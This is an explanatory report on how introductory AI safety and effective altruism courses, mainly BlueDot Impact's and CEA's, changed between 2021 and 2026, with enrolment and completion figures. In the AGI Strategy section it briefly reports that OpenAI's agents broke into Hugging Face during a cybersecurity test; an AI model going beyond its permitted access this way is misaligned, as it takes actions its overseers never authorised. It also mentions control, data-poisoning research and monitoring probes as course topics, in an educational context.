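ChatGPT better explains why interest in AI safety continued to grow. In March 2023, Nyandoro reported that the Harvard group had become more active as public concern about AI increased. It had 35 members and about 50 other students in its fellowship. These figures do not show a sudden jump from the previous autumn, when about 60 people were still attending the Harvard and MIT course near the end of term. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, a later page from the Harvard group under its new name, lists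 "over a hundred" applicants each semester and an acceptance rate of about half. The fellowship had run four times by the end of 2023, but the page does not give separate totals for each round, so any increase after ChatGPT cannot be measured.

In March 2023, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy invited MacAskill and staff from CEA and 80,000 Hours to discuss whether EA should recruit more for particular causes and less for itself. The group met only twice. *Update on cause area focus working group* named three prompts for the wider debate: FTX's collapse, rapid progress in AI, and growing acceptance of concerns about AI risk. *On focusing resources more on particular fields vs EA per se*, from June 2023, considered the same choice for biosecurity, global health and farmed animals as well as AI. One supporter of separate AI safety recruitment had proposed it before FTX failed, and thought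 the collapse had mattered much less than the increased interest in AI.

ChatGPT also gave organisers a reason to doubt the value of AI courses. Jeyapragasan had seen the courses partly as a way to tell capable students about a danger they would otherwise miss. He thought this outreach might be much less useful than it had been six months earlier, now that newspapers and politicians were discussing the danger.

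## How have the AI safety courses changed since 2023?

BlueDot Impact now tells newcomers to start with a five-week course in which they decide which dangers from AI matter most and what they will do about them. Ngo's earlier syllabus covered research on a single problem, alignment. BlueDot made the change in stages between 2023 and 2026, and one of the first things it removed was the most theoretical week of the old course.

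### Agent foundations

In early 2023, groups on the alignment course could choose agent foundations for their last week of reading, but a year later this was no longer an option. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan*, which facilitators used for the March 2024 course, has seven taught sessions. The technical ones cover training with human or AI feedback, scalable oversight and interpretability, all areas where researchers can test ideas on existing systems.

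One organiser, who had run an advanced AI safety fellowship, responded by proposing a separate course on conceptual alignment. Conceptual alignment research tries to clarify the problem itself, mostly through argument and mathematics rather than experiments. The course would be for people who had been reading about AI safety for months or years. They would meet twice a week, once to discuss the readings and once to try out their own ideas on each other.

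The same organiser still thought BlueDot's decision was reasonable. If very capable AI could arrive soon, slow theoretical work is less likely to be ready in time. Most beginners would also gain little from a single week on the subject, and many might wonder why they were studying it. Bernardi agreed that follow-on courses could be more specialised and suggested asking three to five experts what mattered most before drafting a syllabus.

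These replies justify dropping one week, but a facilitator on the June 2024 course complained more broadly that the techniques it taught did not help people understand how to address the fundamental problems of alignment. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) recorded this complaint without directly answering it, but agreed with other facilitators that the course was not clear enough about its focus on catastrophic risks. For example, a participant could learn how developers train a chatbot with human ratings without seeing why the method might fail when the system is far more capable than the people rating it.

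### Two 13-week courses

By 2024, the weekly meeting had become much more structured than a discussion of the readings. Participants prepared for two to three hours, then met for an hour and 50 minutes. In the first taught session, they imagined that a secretive company would release an AI that could do many remote jobs within 24 hours, and that only they and the company knew. The group had to agree on a plan. The facilitator then announced that North Korea had stolen the model and was threatening to use it unless the United States helped expand its nuclear weapons programme.

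In the second session, participants voted on statements such as "Good AIs will protect us from bad AIs" and discussed their disagreements in pairs. They also taught each other about real cases of misalignment they had researched beforehand. Each learner then had to explain the case to the whole group, which quickly showed whether the pair had understood it.

The June round added a session on robustness (making systems hard to trick), unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge from a model) and control (limiting the harm a misaligned system could do). Participants found control less relevant than the other topics, and Jones considered dropping it. By 2026, control was one of the main topics in BlueDot's technical course.

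Jones thought participants learned the techniques very well, but that BlueDot was only "okay, but not excellent" at building their motivation and skills. Hiring managers had told BlueDot that people trying to enter the field often lacked critical thinking, clear writing and the ability to tell good research ideas from bad ones. These skills aren't specific to alignment, and more readings on alignment would probably not have helped much. Participants got some practice from the four-week project, which half of them submitted, but Jones thought most had only gone from "poor" to "okay" at judging research ideas.

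The alignment and governance courses had also become more similar. In September 2024, BlueDot Impact described each as four weeks of introduction, four weeks of core material and five weeks of projects. The two courses shared almost two-thirds of their content, and people who took both complained about the repetition. Applicants could wait three months for a course to begin and might lose interest in that time.

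BlueDot proposed dividing the courses into parts. Anyone could start a self-paced, five-session introduction without applying, then apply for a shorter course on alignment or governance, and perhaps do a project afterwards. This would let people who already worked in AI safety skip the project. BlueDot said the main drawback was that fewer people might do a project if they had to sign up for it separately.

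Most of this eventually happened, except that BlueDot kept the facilitators and the application form for its longer introduction. The self-paced introduction it created, called Future of AI, lasted only two hours.

### From alignment to "defence in depth"

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, a model whose results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot's staff concluded that their courses were not comprehensive enough given how fast AI was progressing, and interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety about what was missing. The interviewees disagreed considerably. Those most worried about malicious users tended to favour central government control of AI training, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred to spread AI widely and make society more resilient.

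In 2025, BlueDot Impact responded with a framework called defence in depth, borrowed from fields such as nuclear safety and aviation. Its five layers are preventing the training of dangerous AI, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what systems can do, withstanding the harm they cause, and adapting society to AGI. If one layer fails, another may still work. Three layers that each stop 90% of threats would let through one threat in 1,000 if they fail independently, but could let through as many as one in ten if the same weakness defeats all three. The framework is therefore useful for sorting possible jobs, but not for estimating how much safety the layers would provide.

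Alignment research now belonged mainly to one of the five layers. BlueDot wanted to train "an entire defensive workforce", including treaty negotiators, chip security experts, crisis responders and economists. Besides AGI Strategy, AI Governance and Technical AI Safety, it planned a course called Defensive Engineering for people who build resilient infrastructure. The 2026 courses were AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity, a subject BlueDot was already teaching in 2024.

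### AGI Strategy

BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* takes 25 hours, over five days or five weeks. For each of the five units, participants read and write for three hours, then join about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour discussion led by an AI safety expert. BlueDot revised the course between the spring and September of 2026. *Technical AI Safety* has a similar format but six units.

| Unit | AGI Strategy, spring 2026 | AGI Strategy, September 2026 | Technical AI Safety, 2026 |
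|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Racing to a Better Future | The Race to AGI | The technical challenge with AI |
| 2 | Drivers of AI Progress | Drivers of AI Progress | Training safer models |
| 3 | Pathways to Harm | Pathways to Harm | Detecting danger |
| 4 | Defence in Depth | Strategies for the AGI Transition | Understanding AI |
| 5 | Start Contributing | Start Contributing | Minimising harm |
| 6 | None | None | Start contributing |

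In the first unit, participants consider what future they want, and why companies and governments might race towards AGI even if they would all prefer to go more slowly. The spring readings in BlueDot Impact's *Racing to a Better Future* included *It's practically impossible to run a big AI company ethically*. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. By September, BlueDot Impact had added a part on responding to the incident.

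The second unit covers what drives AI progress and whether AI could speed up its own development. The third covers how AI could cause disaster. In the spring edition, BlueDot Impact let participants choose between concentrated power, gradual disempowerment (people slowly losing influence as AI takes over their roles), pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The September edition has parts on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse, which gives a clearer place to loss of control, the central worry of the old alignment course.

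The fourth unit is about possible responses. In spring, BlueDot Impact taught three of its five layers of defence. For the "prevent" layer, BlueDot's *Defence in Depth* paired an open letter calling for an international AI treaty with a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* that predicts the US government will take charge of building AGI. For the "withstand" layer, the required reading was *d/acc: one year later*, which argues for developing technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

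By September, BlueDot had replaced the layers with parts on the technical challenge, the period after the transition, and whether to slow AI development. Participants also examine objections and write their own assessment of the situation. Objections take up one part of one unit, which is still much less than the EA introduction's week of criticism.

In the last unit, participants choose an area to focus on, read about it for an hour and write a plan. BlueDot provides a template for the plan, written by Erwan. Participants can also write a one-page summary. One participant, who worked on science and innovation in Nigeria, liked that the course moved deliberately from understanding the situation to what a person could do about it.

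Participants in AGI Strategy have to produce written exercises, an assessment and a plan. The 2024 alignment course required less planning but set aside about 20 hours for a project. AGI Strategy puts more emphasis on action but requires less finished work.

AGI Strategy also brings back the comparison of problems, which the original AI course left out. Participants compare threats and choose one to work on, though from a narrower range than EA fellows had. They can choose engineered pandemics or authoritarian government, but the course does not cover whether global health or animal welfare would be a better use of a career.

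### Technical AI Safety and the separate project

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours and is the closest successor to the old alignment course. BlueDot strongly recommends taking *AGI Strategy* first but does not require it.

After an introduction to the technical challenge, participants learn how developers try to make models safer during training by choosing what data to include and rewarding good behaviour. A participant's 2025 summary, also called *Technical AI Safety*, mentions research by Anthropic showing that a small amount of maliciously altered data can affect models of any size. The third unit is about evaluations, which test what a model can do and whether it would do something dangerous. Participants choose Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and spend an hour on how that company tests its models.

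The fourth unit covers interpretability. In the fifth, participants assume that some dangerous behaviour will get past the earlier safeguards, and look for ways to limit the damage. One method is to "break the kill chain" by stopping just one of the steps an attack requires. To release a pathogen, for example, an attacker has to design it, obtain materials, produce it and spread it.

BlueDot Impact's course outline lists almost three hours of preparation for the last unit, including an hour to write the one-page summary, which this outline does not mark as optional. The readings in *Start contributing* show the new emphasis. One is called *Become a person who Actually Does Things*, and another is meant to help software engineers make a first contribution within a week.

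Graduates can then apply for a project sprint. BlueDot Impact expects them to spend 25 hours on the project, report their progress each week and publish the result. In the January 2026 round, Ivan Wiryadi tested "probes", simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect high-stakes conversations. Other researchers had built the probes without any Indonesian text, and he tested whether they would still work in that language. On one of Meta's Llama models, the average score fell only from 0.905 to 0.896, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes lost considerably more accuracy on realistic conversations than on the artificial examples used to train them, and he concluded that this was the more serious problem.

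A beginner can evidently produce a small, useful result in this format. But BlueDot chose Wiryadi's project as an outstanding submission, so it is weak evidence of what a typical participant produces.

### Courses as a way to find people

BlueDot now chooses applicants largely by what they are likely to do afterwards. In *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?*, Ang (2026) wrote that BlueDot rejected more than half of applications to that course. She advised people to consider whether they were focused on the most advanced AI, had a specific reason to take the course now and would act on it within six months. Neither a strong CV nor a plan only to "apply for fellowships" was enough.

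Frontier AI Governance is even stricter. BlueDot's Joshua Landes wrote in the same month that it rejected about 75% of applicants, mostly because they had applied to the wrong course. The course covers how to govern systems that might soon be more capable than people, and applicants need to have taken AGI Strategy or know the equivalent. Landes directed people interested in company compliance or biased hiring tools elsewhere, and warned AGI Strategy graduates that they might be rejected if their main next step was to take another course.

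This makes sense if the aim is to get people into government and AI companies, but it could exclude careful people who are undecided. A newcomer who does not yet know whether the danger is real will find it hard to explain what they will do about it within six months. BlueDot sends such people to the two-hour self-paced course, which has no group or facilitator to argue with.

BlueDot is open about using its courses to recruit. It calls its Technical AI Safety course part of a "talent pipeline", looks for promising participants while the course is running, and introduces them to employers. The EA fellowship was also used to both teach and recruit, but BlueDot tells applicants this in advance.

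#### Grants and experiments

BlueDot also gives some participants money to continue. By mid-April 2026 its rapid grants programme had made 77 grants worth a little over $50,000, most of them a few hundred dollars for computing costs. Landes described six larger ones totalling $26,000, including $4,800 for meetups across Poland, $4,200 to run the project sprint in Buenos Aires, and $8,000 for someone to leave a start-up programme and test an idea for an AI safety company. BlueDot then raised the maximum grant to $10,000 and extended the programme to events and community building. It offers separate grants for people changing careers.

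Some of BlueDot Impact's experiments went further and tried to start organisations. In one, it brought seven people to its office for five days, hoping that at least two of them would found something together. They wrote six documents, each setting out a problem and a possible solution, but BlueDot was not yet sure whether it had found its pair of founders. It also tested a "startup studio" that would first work on stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics. BlueDot said that about 2,000 people worked full-time on AI safety and that it believed the field needed 100,000 by 2030. Existing organisations could not employ that many people, which helps explain the interest in founders.

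BlueDot Impact experimented with a slower format in *Context Week*, which brought 24 people to Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California, from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Some were exploring AI safety and others already worked in it. They read primary sources, debated positions the organisers had assigned them, and compared strategies for dealing with advanced AI. They also wrote career memos covering their options, next steps and open questions.

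BlueDot evidently thought newcomers needed a picture of the field as well as encouragement to act. Context Week was based on the idea that four days of reading and talking with practitioners might give them one. Assigned debates are particularly useful here because participants have to construct arguments they may not believe.

### Student courses at MIT and Harvard

Not all university groups followed BlueDot. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) kept the old name and much of the old syllabus. After an apparently optional, self-paced introduction to machine learning, students spend one week on reward misspecification and another on goal misgeneralisation and deception. They then study threats, control and oversight, interpretability and evaluations. One week covers governance, including liability law and US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The last week is on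 research and careers.

The course has no homework, so students do any reading in the meeting, as in the Harvard and MIT course of 2022. This format suits students who are interested but lack time, or who will not reliably prepare. Everyone discusses the text while it is fresh, but they read less. If MIT's eight weekly meetings last two hours, as Harvard's do, the course takes 16 hours, a little over half as long as Technical AI Safety.

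MIT combines technical research and policy in one course, while Harvard's AISST leaves governance out of its technical fellowship and covers it in a separate Governance, Policy, & Strategy Fellowship. Students can take both. AISST expects technical fellows to know the basics of machine learning already. Harvard's approach saves time for students who know what they want to do, but a computer scientist who takes only the technical fellowship will not have compared research with policy, as BlueDot encourages people to do before they specialise.

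### Sharing a course between local groups

Many local groups have no experienced researchers and little time to write a syllabus. One student organiser adapted BlueDot's 2024 materials into slides and used them to guide the conversation. Some students got the most value from a different session, where they watched a video by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which he builds a small language model from scratch.

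AI Safety Collab makes this kind of borrowing easier. ENAIS, a European network for AI safety, provides resources and organisational support, and local groups run the course. This model assumes that newcomers need a group nearby and that its organisers need help with the work behind a course. *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, a listing on an effective altruism website, describes the programme's education as "impactful", but the description was generated by AI and is weak evidence of quality. The listing also places the course under "Building effective altruism" and suggests it as a way to become more involved in EA, so at least on that website, an AI safety course could still be a route into the movement.

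### One book instead of a reading list

Lens Academy assumes that newcomers have plenty to read but no good way to tell whether they have understood it. Its six-week introductory course is based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *Reflections on Lens Academy*, a participant's account, describes how the course works.

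After each reading, participants write down everything they can remember without looking back at the text. They then note what confused them and which claims they doubted before answering questions about the argument. An AI tutor explains difficult passages and comments on their answers. Participants also discuss the book in weekly groups and have a partner who checks that they have done the reading.

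The participant thought that following one argument for six weeks made the discussions deeper than a collection of papers would have. Trying to recall a text is a well-established way to remember it, so the method is plausible. The choice of book is more debatable, because a beginner who reads mainly Yudkowsky and Soares will learn one of the most pessimistic positions in the field thoroughly but may not know how many AI safety researchers disagree with it. It helps to ask participants which claims they doubt, although they need some knowledge of the alternatives to answer well.

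The participant already believed AI safety was important, so the account does not show how the course would affect a sceptic. Lens Academy's founder replied that the book was imperfect but made a relatively compelling introductory case that AI could take over. The academy's other courses use many separate readings, and the founder expected to add some to this one, especially on organisations in the field and participants' possible next steps.

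## How many people took each course, and did the fellowship survive?

The fellowship survived, although fewer people probably take it online now than in 2021. BlueDot's courses have grown much faster. Their sizes are harder to compare because CEA and BlueDot count different things.

| Year | EA introduction | AI safety courses |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 845 started online and about 1,503 in person | 168 took part in the summer round of AISF, after a pilot with ten |
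| 2022 | No annual total | 400 participants (BlueDot) |
| 2023 | No annual total; 622 took part in all of CEA's online programmes up to the May round | 900 trained (BlueDot) |
| 2024 | 561 graduates of all CEA's online courses; about 763 graduates of fellowships at groups it supported | 3,500 trained (BlueDot) |
| 2025 | 769 graduates of all CEA's online courses; about 935 graduates of fellowships at groups it supported | No annual total |
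| 2026 | No total yet | More than 10,000 trained since the start (BlueDot) |

### The EA introduction since 2021

The figures for 2021 are the most detailed. CEA Groups Team and colleagues reported how many people started a programme in each quarter. The online introduction had 302 starters in the first quarter, 245 in the second, 147 in the third and 151 in the fourth. The estimated in-person figures were 380, 114, 718 and 291. Even during the pandemic, more people started the fellowship in a local group than through CEA's online course over the year as a whole.

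Counts for the same months don't always agree. Chua and Abele reported 959 participants in all of CEA's online programmes in the first half of 2021, but the later quarterly figures add up to 1,010. Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA update, Q1 2021* (2021) reported that 1,082 people took some kind of fellowship that quarter, up from 310 the quarter before, but the start of the series is unreliable because CEA did not have a full record of the earlier fellowships.

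The number of people starting the online introduction fell by half between the beginning and end of 2021. CEA suggested that the first rounds had served people who had been waiting for such a course, and that students went back to meeting in person when they could. The in-person figures support the second explanation. Across both formats, the number of people starting the introduction rose from 1,041 in the first half of the year to 1,307 in the second. AISF was far too small in 2021 to have caused the online decline.

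Participation later fell more broadly. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA)'s *Midyear update* (2023), 622 people had taken part in its online programmes that year by the May round, about 38% fewer than in the first half of 2021. In *Estimating EA growth rates*, Li (2023) projected that the online introduction would have 18% fewer participants in 2023 than in 2022, and all the online programmes together 11% fewer. Li, who worked at CEA, made these projections in August by assuming that the rest of the year would look like that month, and warned readers not to trust individual figures too much.

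A reader who commented on *CEA: still doing CEA things* (2023) had expected strong growth and was surprised that participation was flat or falling and that fewer people were completing most of the sessions. Some of the decline may reflect CEA's priorities as well as students' interest. CEA was not trying very hard to attract more newcomers at the time, because it thought EA was already gaining them at a healthy rate or faster. It preferred to help people who had heard of EA understand it better.

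In 2025, CEA made growth a central aim. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026) reported in *CEA is growing again* that graduates of CEA's online courses increased by 37%, from 561 to 769. Graduates of introductory fellowships rose from about 650 to 700 at the groups CEA supports more lightly, and from 113 to 235 at a few universities where it was testing closer support. The post gives the last increase as 209%, but it was about 108%.

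The 2024 and 2025 figures count graduates, while the 2021 figures count people who started, so they aren't directly comparable. In 2021, 1,553 people started one of CEA's online programmes and about 67% completed it, or around 1,040 graduates. The 2024 figure is a little over half of that, and the 2025 figure is about three-quarters. CEA may have changed its definition of a graduate. The 2025 total may also include people who took a new four-day career bootcamp, so the recovery in the eight-week courses alone could be smaller.

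Annual totals for the introductory fellowship are missing after 2021. CEA used to publish participation data on a public dashboard, but Li and colleagues told a reader in February 2026 that they had not been able to prioritise maintaining it.

### How many people has BlueDot trained?

BlueDot Impact lists 400 participants for 2022, 900 people trained for 2023, 3,500 for 2024 and more than 10,000 for 2026. The 2026 figure is cumulative, because BlueDot also gives it as the number of people who have ever taken its courses, but BlueDot doesn't explain whether the 2023 and 2024 figures are annual or cumulative. If they are annual, it had trained 4,800 people by the end of 2024 and has trained more than 5,200 since. If they are cumulative, it trained 500 new people in 2023, 2,600 in 2024 and more than 6,500 since. Its courses grew quickly in either case.

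The total includes people who took biosecurity courses, and BlueDot does not publish a breakdown by subject or define "trained". If the term covers everyone who began a course, a quarter or more of the 10,000 may not have finished.

A person trained in 2024 may also have done much more work than one trained in 2026. The 2024 alignment course took roughly 50 to 60 hours, including its project. AGI Strategy, BlueDot's standard introduction, takes 25 hours and leaves the project for later. The EA introduction is now about as long, at 28 hours (three and a half hours a week for eight weeks).

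Local groups also make the comparison harder. CEA advertises more than 3,000 learners for its online course, compared with BlueDot's 10,000. But about 1,500 people started the EA fellowship in person in 2021, and local groups produced about 1,700 more graduates in 2024 and 2025 combined. BlueDot's total presumably leaves out students who took AI safety courses run by campus groups such as Harvard's or Georgia Tech's, and nobody seems to have added those up. The number of people who took each movement's introductory courses may be closer than the online totals are.

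Interest in the subject is only part of the reason BlueDot grew. It has also raised $71 million, employs 20 people and pays for advertising. For the June 2024 alignment course, Jones calculated that LinkedIn advertisements cost about £228 for each applicant BlueDot accepted, and Twitter advertisements about £345. On Reddit it paid more than £1,500 for a single application and accepted nobody. EA groups also advertise. James Herbert of EA Netherlands, commenting on the 2026 post, said its introductory course cost about €149 to run and advertise for each of the 87 people who completed it. An organisation that spends more on finding applicants should get more of them, even if the public is equally interested in both subjects.

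### How many finished?

Bernardi put BlueDot's average completion rate at about 75% and AISF's closer to 80%, but he did not define completion. Other measures are more precise, but few of them are comparable with each other.

| Course | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| CEA's online programmes, 2021 | Attending seven of eight sessions | About 67% |
| CEA's online programmes, 2021 | Also submitting written work for missed sessions | 20–55% |
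| AISF, summer 2021 | Attending at least three-quarters of the discussions | About 71% |
| BlueDot alignment course, February 2023 | Submitting a project | 17% |
| BlueDot alignment course, March 2024 | Attending session eight | 71% |
| BlueDot alignment course, March 2024 | Submitting a project | 36% |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | Attending session eight | 67% |
| BlueDot alignment course, June 2024 | Submitting a project | 50% |

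The fairest comparison is between the two courses in 2021. Completing AISF meant attending at least three-quarters of its seven weekly discussions, so at least six, or 86%. CEA required seven out of eight, or 88%. By these similar standards, about 71% completed AISF and about 67% completed CEA's online programmes. The courses had different applicants, so a gap of four percentage points is too small to show that either retained people better.

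The match between the 67% from June 2024 and CEA's figure is a coincidence. The 67% counts only people who came to session eight, even if they had missed several earlier meetings. Jones thought that adding a week to the course had probably lowered attendance. Small groups also caused trouble because when too many members left, BlueDot disbanded the group and moved the others, sometimes to a different meeting time.

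Many more people came to the meetings than did the written work. Only 20–55% of CEA's participants met its stricter rule, and between 17% and 50% of BlueDot's submitted a project. These percentages aren't comparable, because a project takes about 20 hours and a note on a missed session takes far less. Before the June 2024 round, BlueDot began keeping people in the same group for the project, asking them to set weekly goals, and giving them templates for the proposal and the final report. Its submission rate then rose, and Jones suspected that these changes had helped. Judges also rated 56% of the submissions as high-quality, up from 42% in March, so the share of all participants who produced a high-quality project rose from 15% to 28%.

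CEA instead tested knowledge in its exit survey, where 40–50% of introductory participants answered at least nine out of ten multiple-choice questions correctly. CEA took this as a sign that the course was conveying the ideas reasonably accurately. People who had dropped out were presumably less likely to take the survey, so its results are weak evidence of what they had learned.

### The introduction in 2026

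The Centre for Effective Altruism still runs the course and has scheduled the next round for 2 November to 27 December 2026, according to its *Courses on effective altruism*. Earlier in the year, it took applications until 12 April and offered in-person groups in some German cities. It also advertised another application deadline of 13 September.

The course has changed little. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Intro to effective altruism* describes groups of four to eight participants and a facilitator, who meet for an hour and a half each week after about two hours of preparation. The application takes five minutes. The first three weeks still cover effectiveness, differences between charities, and animals.

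The forum post *We're revamping the Intro Fellowship!* (Jemima, 2025) was an April Fools' joke based on *The Lord of the Rings*. It described a programme with no readings that would last about six months, focus on the single problem of destroying a dangerous technology, and include a long group hike. Jemima signed as "Steward of Gondor Uni Groups Team" and added a serious note at the end that the real introduction was accepting applications.

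Local fellowships also continued. In autumn 2025, UChicago EA offered a six-week version and Columbia's group was taking applications. Princeton had a summer round in 2026. For its new career course, however, CEA's staff considered building on the eight-week fellowship but chose a short, intensive bootcamp.

### Why CEA did not switch to AI

In mid-2023, CEA was unsure how to balance AI safety with general EA work. It expected more of the community's attention to go to AI, and was considering a conference on the subject and support for AI safety groups. Any large change had to wait for a new chief executive.

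In August 2024, CEA's new chief executive, Zachary Robinson, wrote in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA* (Robinson, 2024) that CEA would promote a way of choosing problems rather than any one problem. He named four principles: scope sensitivity and impartiality, which the introductory fellowship teaches; seeking the truth over defending one's own ideas; and recognizing that limited resources require choices.

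His main reason was that some people start with the general question of how to do more good with a career or a donation, and he worried that a campaign about one problem would never reach them. He had been one of these people himself. A friend had spent years trying to interest him in AI safety, but he had regarded it as a delusion of privileged people in technology. He then took a job at Open Philanthropy because he wanted to help others as much as possible. There he met people who shared his values but disagreed with him about AI, and after many hours of conversation he changed his mind.

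One person's story cannot show how common this is, and Jeyapragasan had found many more applicants at MIT for AI programmes than for EA ones. But both accounts can be true, because they concern different people. An EA club may not interest a student who likes machine learning, nor an AI club someone like Robinson, so closing either course might lose people whom the other could not easily reach.

Like McCurdy, Robinson thought a general community could move to new problems more easily. A community that cared only about making AI safe might be poorly prepared for questions such as how to govern the world after AGI, or whether digital minds can suffer. People working on different problems can also teach each other. For example, AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare campaigners how to persuade companies to adopt voluntary standards.

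He acknowledged three arguments for the opposing case. In a single large community, a scandal in one part, such as AI safety, can hurt the credibility of others, such as animal campaigners. Some people also take the idea of doing the most good to an unhealthy extreme. And if one problem is much more important than the rest, a specialised organisation can build better expertise and relationships. He concluded that both kinds of work should exist and that CEA was better suited to the general kind. CEA reaffirmed this position in 2025.

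The "principles-first" approach still gave some problems more time than others. The introductory course spent three of its eight weeks on longtermism, AI and the idea that this could be the most important century. At CEA's main conferences in 2023, about a third of the main-stage sessions covered general topics. Of the rest, 64% were on existential risk, 21% on global health and 15% on animals. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention, although he sometimes worried that this went too far.

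Part of the reason was that most of CEA's funding came from Open Philanthropy's team for global catastrophic risks. Robinson would have felt it wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare, and he hoped to find more varied funders. CEA's choice kept the comparison of problems in the introduction, but its funding gave it a reason to favour catastrophic risks in that comparison.

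### What would count as replacement?

The introductory fellowship was replaced for a time in the sense that fewer people took it. Online participation fell after the pandemic peak, was still declining moderately in 2023 and 2024, and partly recovered in 2025. AI courses may have contributed to the later decline, but FTX's collapse, the return to meeting in person and CEA's own priorities are also plausible causes. The figures don't show how much, if any, of the decline was due to each.

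The introductory EA fellowship could also stay the same size while newcomers enter through another course. Given BlueDot's growth, many people probably now first study AI risk there or in a campus AI safety group. Public attention had also moved toward AI risk. In 2023, Li projected that Google searches about existential risk from AGI would rise by 269% that year while searches for effective altruism fell by 21%, although effective altruism still had more than twice as many searches. Many of BlueDot's participants might never have taken an EA fellowship, so its growth doesn't measure how many people EA lost.

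CEA itself helps people find the alternatives. In mid-2026, more than half of the 22 listings in its *Effective altruism courses* were about AI, and only one was plainly about animals. CEA's *The Future of AI Course*, a listing for BlueDot's two-hour course, also lets visitors sign up for the EA introduction. Some people probably take both and so appear in both organisations' totals.

Finally, groups could change what they offer newcomers first, but there is little sign that EA groups did this. The groups CEA supports produced more fellowship graduates in 2025 than in 2024, and they still introduce newcomers to EA by default. Even if no group changes its introduction, newcomers on a campus can start to encounter AI safety first if the EA club shrinks while a separate AI safety club grows. Stanford's EA group opened its fellowship to people anywhere in the world in 2020, but Li and colleagues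 listed it among the groups that CEA revived in 2025.

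## Who joined, and how did they come to see the problem?

Introductory EA fellowships looked for students who wanted to do good but had not settled on a problem. The first AI safety courses looked mainly for people with technical training who were already interested in AI safety. BlueDot now also wants people with experience in policy, security, operations and engineering. Much more information is available about whom these programmes wanted than about who joined.

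### From students to professionals

When BlueDot took over AISF in 2022, it still described its audience in the language of effective altruism. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals Alignment* offered the knowledge and contacts "needed to pursue high-impact careers". "High-impact careers" is the usual EA phrase for jobs that do a lot of good. In one round that year, the organisers offered places to 342 people from 450 applications (76%), but by 2026 BlueDot was rejecting more than half of the applicants to its standard introductory course.

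BlueDot began looking for professionals early. BlueDot Impact's *Who we are* mentions a 2023 pilot of its biosecurity course with 100 people who worked in medicine, public health and synthetic biology. For the June 2024 alignment course, BlueDot advertised on general platforms such as LinkedIn, as well as on Blind, a forum for employees of technology companies, and DEV Community, a site for programmers. According to Jones, advertising on Blind cost about £805 per application, and BlueDot accepted none of those applicants, while DEV Community produced no applications. These results might reflect the advertisements more than the programmers. After the previous round, Jones (2024) had admitted in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that BlueDot's data on paid marketing were poor and that too few people had come from advertisements to analyse.

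In 2026, BlueDot Impact said its AGI Strategy course was intended for specialists who want to redirect their skills, people heading for technical safety or governance jobs who want an overview first, and newcomers "serious about making big moves". It also said recent groups had included teachers, lawyers, engineers, community organisers and people from medicine and academia. The course page does not give the number from each profession, so some may have had only one participant. There is also no information on how many participants were women, where they lived or whether they had previously been involved in EA.

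There are a few clues about participants' nationality. Most AISF participants in 2021 lived outside the UK. In the June 2024 round, some participants and a facilitator complained that the governance discussion centred on the United States or assumed that Russia was a bad actor. The Nigerian participant who praised the structure of AGI Strategy was a microbiologist, and thought many discussions of AI strategy took strong institutions and reliable infrastructure for granted. They wanted to take a mobile laboratory between rural areas to look for dangerous pathogens, but found nobody in biosecurity interested, and felt that the community favoured certain kinds of people and places. The courses evidently reach people outside the United States and Europe, but these comments can't show how many.

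Many of the 2021 applicants had heard about AISF through effective altruism. By June 2026, people without that background were common enough for organisers to treat them as a separate audience. In *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course*, Lili, Kambar and Dennis (2026) invited people to the nine-week Better Futures Fellowship, mainly seeking those who knew EA principles and had thought seriously about cause prioritisation. They also welcomed people with no EA background who were already engaged with AI safety, such as BlueDot graduates, and offered them optional readings on impartiality and longtermism.

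Technical training did not guarantee the abilities employers wanted. Jones considered admitting only people who were already good at critical thinking, writing and judging research ideas, but relatively few applicants to the alignment course would have qualified. In 2024, organisers of university groups still considered graduate students hard to recruit, although Jeyapragasan had found them much more involved in AI groups than in EA groups. Both could be right if EA groups had attracted hardly any graduate students.

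### What organisers wanted

In August 2024, about 15 organisers voted on a list of claims at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. Some cast half votes, presumably because they were undecided.

| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising should explicitly mention existential or catastrophic risk | 9 | 0.5 |
| Outreach should be as truthful as possible, including being "~doomy" | 3.5 | 8 |
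| Introductory fellowships should be selective, for example by accepting under half of applicants | 9 | 2 |
| Groups should select for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| It is fine to hold socials or work sessions jointly with the EA club | 3.5 | 9 |

Almost everyone wanted to name the danger, but most rejected being "doomy" about it. These first two results may be compatible, because the second claim combined honesty with gloom, and an organiser who voted against it may have wanted only a calmer tone. In discussion, the organisers agreed that groups should be open about their focus but could choose between phrases such as "existential risks" and "risks from advanced AI". This was a change from the 2022 advice to leave "existential risk" out of publicity. The Buenos Aires group was less open at first. Its organisers presented their course as an exploration of how AI could transform society,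 and participants gradually discovered the more serious worries in the readings.

In the vote on talent, organisers considered a highly motivated student with no experience in computer science or machine learning. Only three organisers thought a technical fellowship should reject such a student in favour of talent, and everyone wanted to discuss the question further. Some groups had nevertheless begun to require a machine learning course and at least two completed years of university. Organisers also liked application forms that took 15 minutes or more, because they deterred people likely to drop out.

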